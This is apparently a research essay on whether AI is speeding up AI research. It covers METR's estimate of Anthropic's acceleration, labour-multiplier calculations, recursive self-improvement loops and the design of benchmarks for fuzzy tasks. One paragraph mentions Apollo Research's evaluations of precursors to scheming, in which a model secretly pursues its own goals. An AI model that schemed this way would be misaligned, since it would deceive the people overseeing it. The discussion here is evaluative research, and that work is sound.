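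The remaining gap may partly reflect how familiar with the code the companies assume a human to be. METR's task lengths are for newcomers to a project, who in one test took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, adjusting for this difference alone would reduce the ratio of 33 to roughly two to seven. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, without specifying how well that person knows the code.

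Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks, because a machine has to mark them, while real work is messy. METR's results fit this to some extent, since Kinniment and colleagues found shorter horizons on costlier tasks, which should be closer to OpenAI's figures. But costly tasks can have precise goals, and a messy task may be held up only by a missing password. The ratio of 33 is a reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast for real jobs, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from a lack of judgment.

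### Has AI made Anthropic's research faster?

The research feedback account depends on both what agents finish and whether their work makes AI improve faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, investigating the second question. They reviewed data on computing power, staffing, AI use and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

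METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, a range based on its judgment of all the evidence. In METR's main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

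The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR has two explanations for this last, lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

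Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the same pace of progress as before. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased internal models rule out that explanation. A single jump would be much weaker evidence for a feedback loop than a lasting change of pace, because a loop should keep working after the jump.

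METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one instead of double. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. METR based the 80% on its interpretation of evidence from people and data at Anthropic, because no experiment compared work with and without AI help.

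Outsiders can't check much of this interpretation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would probably not have settled the matter.

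Anthropic's own estimate was similar. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of a company document said in August that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement is reassuring, but METR and Anthropic were largely interpreting the same data.

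The result surprised people who knew the field well. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's range starts at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's, so if the true speed-up is near 1.3, there was little reason for surprise.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. She had no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

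Better models come from more training compute and from better software, meaning methods that get more out of the same compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Second, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which we can write as

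software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If only labour increases, it has to grow by the square of the factor by which software progress speeds up. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra assumes a software speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour to maintain the new pace. She therefore suggests the true figure today may be about ten. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, since hiring ten times as many people would help much less.

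The answer is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies the first two steps to different speed-ups, with software supplying between half and two thirds of past progress and AI responsible for all of the change:

| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 3 times |
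| Twice as fast | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times as fast | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Across METR's plausible range, the labour required runs from about twice to 25 times the old amount. These figures also depend on weighting labour and experiment compute equally. If labour counted for 70% and compute for 30%, a 2.5-fold software speed-up would require less than four times the old amount of labour, instead of more than six.

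Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) wrote that such staff surveys are weak evidence because samples are small, the framing of the questions affects the answers, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

A survey at OpenAI suggests a much lower number. The median researcher there would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier coding agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If agents made researchers ten times as productive, it would be strange for them to refuse to give up half of their colleagues to keep the agents. They may have valued those colleagues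 for ideas that agents can't supply, or not have wanted to lose them. Hypothetical questions about headcount are also no easier to answer than questions about speed. Still, the two surveys are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic gets far more out of its agents than OpenAI does.

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If the tasks Claude led had taken people no time, they would have completed 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much work. Most of a tenfold speed-up would therefore have to come from help with the tasks that people still led.

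By Amdahl's law, AI can make research ten times faster only if it speeds up at least 90% of the work researchers used to do. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a stricter version, in which research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If the other work took up half of researchers' time and AI doesn't help with it, they can use at most twice as much code, however fast agents write it. Kwa presents his conclusions about how much AI helps researchers as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

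These checks make Cotra's figure of ten look high, but they don't refute her basic point. A true doubling of overall progress would still require research labour to speed up by more than a factor of two, unless something besides AI was responsible.

### Will the loop keep accelerating?

If AI progress is now twice as fast as it was, it could stay at that pace, keep accelerating or slow down again. Cotra observes that if the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that better models will keep speeding up researchers, who will then produce better models at an increasing rate.

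Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that are easy to run together. One is that AI will soon automate AI research completely. The other is that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second, because the second depends on a loop with three stages:

1. Better models provide more research labour.
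2. More labour increases the total research effort, even if compute stays the same.
3. More effort produces better models.

Each stage can lose some of the gain from the one before, so the same increase in research labour can lead to faster or slower progress. Suppose a step up in capability doubles research labour, but this multiplies total research effort by only 1.4 because experiments still need compute. If the next step of the same size takes 1.3 times as much effort as the last, it will take slightly less time and progress speeds up. If it takes 1.5 times as much effort, it will take longer, and progress slows unless compute or staff grows.

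Davidson raised his estimate of the first stage most, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores seems to have brought a great deal of extra labour. On the second stage, he points out that the pace of progress has roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. This is evidence against economists who expect limited compute to cancel out nearly all the benefit of extra labour. But compute could still become the limit a little later, which he always considered the most plausible version of the objection. Some methods may also be testable only in very large training runs, which no amount of labour can replace.

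METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It had more information than anyone outside Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes. Davidson gives METR's view some weight but still thinks the loop "could go either way". Even if the loop doesn't accelerate, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

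Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on who leads its research and concluded that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027 and could come close to full automation by the end of that year. His extrapolation relies on a very short trend, which began in February with Claude leading less than 1% of the research. The last tasks to be automated may also be quite different from the first 26%.

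### Does choosing a direction limit the loop?

The last research tasks to be automated will probably include deciding what to work on. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. In interviews for its November report, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", careless machine-made work that somebody has to sort through.

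But more experiments can partly make up for poor judgment in AI research. One comment on Kwa's post describes a team that now tests many more product ideas, with about the same share turning out to be good. If 5% of a research team's ideas work and agents let it test 500 a month instead of 100, it gets 25 good ideas instead of five without getting better at choosing them. This works as long as a computer can quickly check whether an idea has worked, for example by testing whether a small model trained with it scores higher.

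Now suppose the team has enough computing power for only 200 experiments. It gets ten good ideas, however fast it codes. It can get more only by buying more compute, using less compute per experiment or choosing experiments better. Judgment therefore becomes more valuable as labour gets cheaper and compute becomes the scarce resource. It is most valuable for the largest training runs, which no company can afford to repeat hundreds of times, and for research whose benefit takes years to show.

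How much this slows the loop depends on how many good decisions research needs and how long people take to make them. If a few experts can choose directions for thousands of agents, progress may stay fast for some time. But the experts also have to interpret the results, so a company that runs ten times as many experiments won't learn ten times as much if the same few people have to read them all.

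Agents may have begun to contribute ideas as well, though the evidence is slight. Interviewees at OpenAI credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. "Helped to generate" could mean that Codex proposed an insight, or that it ran the experiment in which a person noticed something interesting.

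The evidence supports the first part of the research feedback account fairly well. Agents do a substantial share of the technical work at both companies, and Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, mostly because of AI. There is still no evidence for the part that sets the account apart. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, so the feedback loop has so far shown up where a computer can check the results. Faster research might find a method that gives models good judgment, or, as at the start of the "sleepwalking Singularity", it might only make them better at what they already do well.

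OpenAI divides its goals in the same way. In September, it announced that it had reached its target of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

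## Which observations would tell the accounts apart?

Nobody has yet reliably measured *F*, the horizon on fuzzy tasks, over several model releases. A made-up example shows what the data might look like. Let *V*, the horizon on verifiable tasks, be 40 hours now and double every 3.6 months, in line with the figures from Kinniment and colleagues at METR. Let *F* be 2.5 hours now, a number that serves only as an illustration. The formulas for the accounts then give these values of *F*, in hours:

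| Account | Now | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | *V*/*F* after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad transfer | 2.5 | 7.9 | 25 | 80 | 16 |
| Partial transfer, doubling half as fast | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 14 | 91 |
| Partial transfer, ceiling of 8 hours | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 171 |
| Confinement | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 512 |

With a ceiling, *F* follows a logistic curve that flattens as it approaches eight hours. The table leaves out domain-by-domain progress and research feedback because their predictions depend on when developers find a training signal or a new method. Until then, both predict roughly the same flat line as confinement.

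Slower growth and a ceiling give nearly the same result at six months, with 4.5 hours for slower growth and 4.7 for the curve approaching a ceiling. The two differ by a factor of 1.9 after 18 months and about three after two years.

A twofold measurement error would hide most of the other differences too, and METR thinks its choice of tasks alone can shift a horizon by that much. If someone measured *F* at 4.5 hours after six months, the true value could be from 2.2 to 9 hours, a range that includes all four predictions. After 18 months, a measurement of 80 hours would fit only broad transfer, but one of ten hours could fit either slower growth or a ceiling.

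Hours can also mislead when the measurement is accurate. If fuzzy tasks have a stretch where difficulty hardly rises with length, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found in software, the gap between *V* and *F* could seem to close while models barely improved. As a safeguard, Nguyen and Fithian suggest also plotting the success rate at a fixed task length against release date. In the example, with a slope *b* of 0.6, success on eight-hour fuzzy tasks would go like this:

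| Account | Now | 6 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad transfer | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| Partial transfer, doubling half as fast | 33% | 41% | 58% |
| Partial transfer, ceiling of 8 hours | 33% | 42% | 49% |
| Confinement | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Given these percentages, a test at six months would need about 250 fuzzy tasks to have an 80% chance of telling 50% from 41%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. At 18 months, about 40 tasks would be enough to tell 80% from 58%.

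### Designing the test

The basic test compares how models do on fuzzy and verifiable tasks that are otherwise alike. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* explains that if the time a task takes humans captured everything that makes it hard, models would succeed equally often at clean and fuzzy two-hour problems. A difference would show that something besides length matters, but it could be something other than fuzziness.

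*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of general computer use, shows how easily this can happen. Of the tasks people found easy, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard, because most workflows required a lot of looking at the screen and interacting with programs. If the fuzzy half of a test involved more clicking, its scores would be lower for a reason unrelated to judgment. The safest pairs would therefore come from the same project and use the same files and tools. For instance, one task might be to make an analysis run faster without changing its results, and the other to decide which of its surprising results deserves a follow-up.

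The pairs should match in cost as well as length. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* recommends adding up the cost of the human and AI labour a task would need, partly because it is hard to persuade people to do long software tasks without AI. But AI labour keeps getting cheaper, so a task's cost will change from year to year. The post suggests keeping a separate set of tasks for each period.

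People also disagree about which tasks are fuzzy. David Rein of METR mentions in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that one colleague wouldn't call any of METR's tasks messy, because a program can score them all. Measuring fuzziness would be better, for example by how long experts need to grade a result and how often two of them agree.

Statistical methods can't easily correct for poorly matched tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark carry a 5% risk of a fatal mistake per hour of human time, and the other half, which are fuzzier, carry a 50% risk. Among attempts that haven't yet failed, the average risk is 27.5% in the first hour but only about 8% in the fifth, because most attempts at the fuzzy tasks have failed by then. The risk stays constant for each kind of task, but agents appear to become more dependable the longer they work. Toby Ord concluded from fits to METR's data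 that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't distinguish such a fall from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

Matching rules out length, cost and tools as explanations for the gap. But evaluators have to discard every task without a good match, and the remaining tasks may not be typical of real work.

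The fuzzy tasks should come from domains where developers have done no dedicated training. Otherwise, a gain could come from either broad transfer or a new training signal. Holding out a random fifth of an existing benchmark wouldn't be enough because, as Rein says, held-out tasks need to differ systematically from the rest.

Outsiders can't inspect the training data, but they can test models on a domain they keep secret. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes puzzles from a game that Epoch hasn't disclosed. Models have improved at them, though companies probably never trained on that game. Models also do nearly as well at rebuilding large programs in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both are cases of transfer, but both kinds of task have checkable results. Epoch considers it less clear how far the gains extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

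A fuzzy equivalent might have a model rank unpublished manuscripts from a small academic field by how promising they are, though few people can grade answers in an obscure field. The test should also include a few domains where developers have recently started training. The domain-by-domain account predicts gains there, and without those domains the test couldn't distinguish it from the confinement account.

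### Grading it fairly

Expert graders shouldn't know which model produced a result, or they may grade the newest one more generously. It is harder to hide whether a person or a model did the work. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers labelled research proposals as AI-written 46 to 49 percentage points more often when they were AI-written than when they were human-written, though they also suspected about 40% of the human proposals. But the trend in *F* depends mostly on comparing each release with the next, and for that, graders only need to be unable to tell the releases apart.

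AI graders are much cheaper, but switching from one to another could hide the effect. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded one another's projects. For the same writer, the most and least generous graders differed by 28 percentage points on average, and by as much as 54. In the worked example, slower growth would raise success on eight-hour tasks by only 25 points in 18 months. Models also gave their own submissions about nine points more than the other graders did. Six of the seven graders largely agreed on which submissions were better, though, so AI graders might be useful for screening out obvious failures.

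People should grade the rest, because automated judges reproduced experts' preferences only partially, or little better than chance, in studies that *rTaste* (2026) cites. The grades should also be finer than pass or fail, because models can improve for years before any attempt passes, as *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* showed with its 14 requirements.

Paid human baselines show whether the tasks are possible at all and how strict the graders are. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests research taste, is a good example. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field. At least two experts then attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the human baseline.

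The experts in *TasteVal* worked with the same computing power, time and AI coding assistant as the models, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This keeps programming skill from deciding the comparison, which should therefore mostly measure taste. But the models are compared with the best human attempt, which is a high standard, and a third expert could raise it further.

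The test has to cover several model releases, because measuring the gap once can't show whether it is growing. Evaluators should rerun older models alongside each new one. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compared older and newer versions of two Claude models, then began to repeat the comparisons about a day later. Only one of the two differences held up. Repeating a comparison is fairly easy, but companies eventually retire old models, and evaluators have to wait for new ones.

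Finally, the evaluators need to agree in advance which results would support each account. In the worked example, they might decide that a *V*/*F* ratio below 40 after 18 months supports broad transfer, one between 40 and 300 supports partial transfer, and anything higher supports confinement. These limits lie about halfway between the accounts' predictions on a logarithmic scale.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, used such criteria to test the claim that agents can't tell whether their work will hold up on hidden test cases. Before reading the agents' forecasts, the researchers set two conditions for supporting the claim. The forecasts had to be higher than the actual scores, and agents had to expect less than half of the drop from their development scores to their hidden ones where that drop was largest. Every model was overconfident, by 13 to 40 points on average.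 Agents expected 27% of the drop on one kind of task but 55% on another, so the second condition narrowly failed. If the researchers hadn't set the conditions in advance, they might have accepted 55% as close enough.

Setting the limits in advance costs no money, but it makes it harder to correct faults found later, such as a task that nobody could have solved. The plan should therefore also include rules for when evaluators may drop a task.

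### What the test would cost

A rough budget shows which parts are expensive. Suppose the test has 40 pairs of eight-hour tasks and covers four model releases, and each model attempts every task twice. Two people also attempt every task, two experts grade every result on the fuzzy half, and everyone earns $100 an hour.

| Item | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Creating and reviewing 80 tasks | 8,400 | $840,000 |
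| Human baselines | 1,280 | $128,000 |
| Grading | 320 | $32,000 |
| Running the agents | none | $7,000 |

The hours for creating tasks come from *FDE-Gym* (2026), in which agents deliver work to simulated stakeholders. Industry experts spent over 10,000 hours on its 20 original tasks and 75 variants, or about 105 hours each. The agents' cost is based on the average of $10.80 per run in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), where agents spent about an hour and a half on each long command-line task. Fuzzy work could easily cost more, but even ten times as much would be less than the cost of the human baselines.

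About $1 million is a lot for an academic group, but not unusual for this kind of work. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, involved hundreds of experts and probably cost millions, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). A version of the test meant to give an answer in six months, with 250 pairs, would cost around $6 million. Waiting a year longer is much cheaper, but the answer may come too late to be useful.

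*Benchmarking real work* proposes a way to save most of the money spent on creating tasks, by collecting them from work that people are doing anyway:

1. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down roughly what the job should achieve.
2. The engineer does the work and saves the result.
3. An AI turns the notes into full instructions and a list of grading conditions, which the engineer checks.
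4. An agent attempts the job from the saved copy.
5. The engineer, or another AI using the conditions, grades the result.

Someone who has just done a job can judge another attempt at it quickly. According to the post, grading an attempt should take less than 5% of the time the job took, or under 24 minutes for an eight-hour job. The budget's grading estimate uses this figure, and would be too low for experts who are new to the task. The engineer will recognise their own solution, but can still grade two models' attempts without knowing which model produced which.

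The proposal doesn't cover the fuzziest work, such as writing a strategy document or doing exploratory research. For that, the post suggests giving an agent an ambitious research goal that is clear enough to grade. The agent would have to set priorities and manage resources, though nobody would grade those decisions separately. This is a sensible test of tactical taste, but somebody else still chooses the goal.

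### Signs to watch in the meantime

Until someone runs such a test, the accounts also differ on things that people can observe less formally:

- The ratio of *V* to *F* across releases. In the worked example, it stays at 16 under broad transfer, doubles every 7.2 months if *F* grows half as fast as *V*, and doubles every 3.6 months under confinement. With a ceiling, it rises slowly at first and then almost as fast as under confinement. A fall in one domain would suggest that developers had found a training signal for it.
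- Gains in fuzzy domains that nobody trained on. Large, steady gains would favour broad transfer, smaller ones partial transfer, and none confinement or domain-by-domain progress. A sudden jump in many such domains at once would suggest research feedback.
- The delay between a new training signal and a gain. If progress is domain by domain, a field should be almost flat until the signal arrives and then improve within a release or two. Under broad transfer, the field should already be improving, so the signal makes less difference. Partial transfer lies in between. Confinement allows a gain only if the signal makes the task close to verifiable. Under research feedback, one new method should help many fields that have no signal of their own.
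- How often people have to step in on comparable tasks. If this falls as fast for fuzzy work as it did for verifiable work some months earlier, that supports broad transfer. A slower fall supports partial transfer, and a fall only in trained fields supports the domain-by-domain account.

All of these signs can mislead. Scores in different domains tend to rise together, which could be a sign of broad transfer. But Epoch AI points out that companies may be working hard on each domain separately, for instance by buying training data for every one. Scores would then rise together even if the domain-by-domain account were right.

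Flat scores in a domain aren't necessarily evidence of confinement either. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise whole figures from scattered visual cues. GPT-5.1 did only 0.7 percentage points better than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.5 then did 6.7 points worse than GPT-5.1. General progress evidently doesn't improve everything, but this task takes perception and little judgment. A flat result is stronger evidence of confinement when the same models do well at a verifiable task with the same inputs.

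The delay after a new training signal may be the hardest sign to use, because companies seldom announce when they start training on a field. Outsiders would have to guess the date, for example from when a company began hiring experts in that field.

Changes in what people delegate can distort the rate of intervention, but evaluators can avoid this by holding the task fixed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. This task was verifiable because a program can time the script. If METR repeated the experiment with a fuzzy task and blind graders, it could see whether newer models save people as much time there.

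### Can simpler skills give early warning?

Long tests are slow and expensive, so some researchers look for precursor skills, simpler abilities that long tasks depend on. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues chose persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They wrote programs that generate simple tests of each skill, then compared models' scores on these tests with the models' scores on SWE-bench. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Results on one test of about ten steps strongly predicted results on other tests that take hundreds of steps.

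These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because better models tend to be better at everything. Two tests that each correlated 0.97 with general ability, and had nothing else in common, would still correlate about 0.94 with each other. To show that adaptability itself matters, researchers would need to compare models with similar general ability but different adaptability. Brown and colleagues predicted SWE-bench scores correctly, but with large error bars. SWE-bench is also verifiable, and none of these results show that the same skills predict success at fuzzy work.

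*TrajLong* (2026) partly avoids the problem by comparing six differently trained versions of one model. Versions that improved more on a simple test of finding several pieces of information in a long text also tended to improve more on a test of agents using tools. The rank correlation was 0.81, which, with only six versions, falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Precursor tests have also failed. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* found that tests meant to give early warning of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, were too unreliable for that purpose. Apollo recommends measuring the ability of interest directly wherever possible. The set of tests was small, and scheming is quite different from research taste, but the advice applies here too.

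A predictor that worked on earlier models can fail on a new kind of model. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), AI judges predicted how capable newer models were by reading transcripts from benchmarks that had become too easy. Judges that predated reasoning models underestimated them, and hiding the reasoning from the judges removed only about half of the error. Predictions also got worse the further a new model was ahead of the ones the judges could compare it with, except when the judges compared transcripts in pairs.

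This matters most for the research feedback account, which expects a new method to change how models work. A precursor test that had predicted fuzzy success accurately might fail once that happens. If someone develops a precursor test for judgment, it could draw on failures that evaluators have already seen, such as not noticing that a broken experiment caused a surprising result. Among models that are equally good at verifiable work, it would still have to predict which ones do better at long, fuzzy work.

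### How much should one result change our minds?

Bayes' rule shows how much a single observation should shift our confidence in the accounts. We multiply each account's prior probability by the chance of the observation if that account is true, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. Suppose someone starts with the priors below and learns that *F* more than doubled in six months in a domain where developers had done no training:

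| Account | Prior | Chance of seeing this | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad transfer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Partial transfer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Confinement | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The inputs are illustrative, but they fit the curves. In the worked example, *F* roughly triples in six months under broad transfer, rises by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9 under partial transfer, and doesn't change under confinement. Measurement error accounts for the remaining uncertainty. The result, a doubling, nearly rules out confinement but leaves partial transfer with a decent chance, because it is only slightly more than partial transfer predicts.

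If *F* had not doubled, the posteriors would be about 0.20 for broad transfer, 0.47 for partial transfer and 0.32 for confinement. So six months of data could halve confidence in broad transfer, even though a result just short of doubling might come from measurement error.

If developers had instead trained on the tested domain, a large gain would be likely under all three accounts, say with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The posteriors would then be 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17, which are close to the priors, so the same measurement that almost eliminated confinement before would barely help us distinguish the accounts.

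Usually we wouldn't know whether they had trained on it. If we thought there was an even chance that they had, whichever account is true, we would average the two sets of chances to get 0.75, 0.5 and 0.325. The posteriors would then be about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

If the developers then showed that they hadn't trained on the domain, the probability of broad transfer would rise from 0.53 to 0.68. If *F* also more than doubled in a second untrained domain, the probability would rise to 0.84, assuming the two results were independent. But the same graders would probably judge the same models in both domains, so the results would share some errors and the real increase would be smaller. Evaluators could therefore learn about as much from a developer's records of what it trained on as from testing a second domain.
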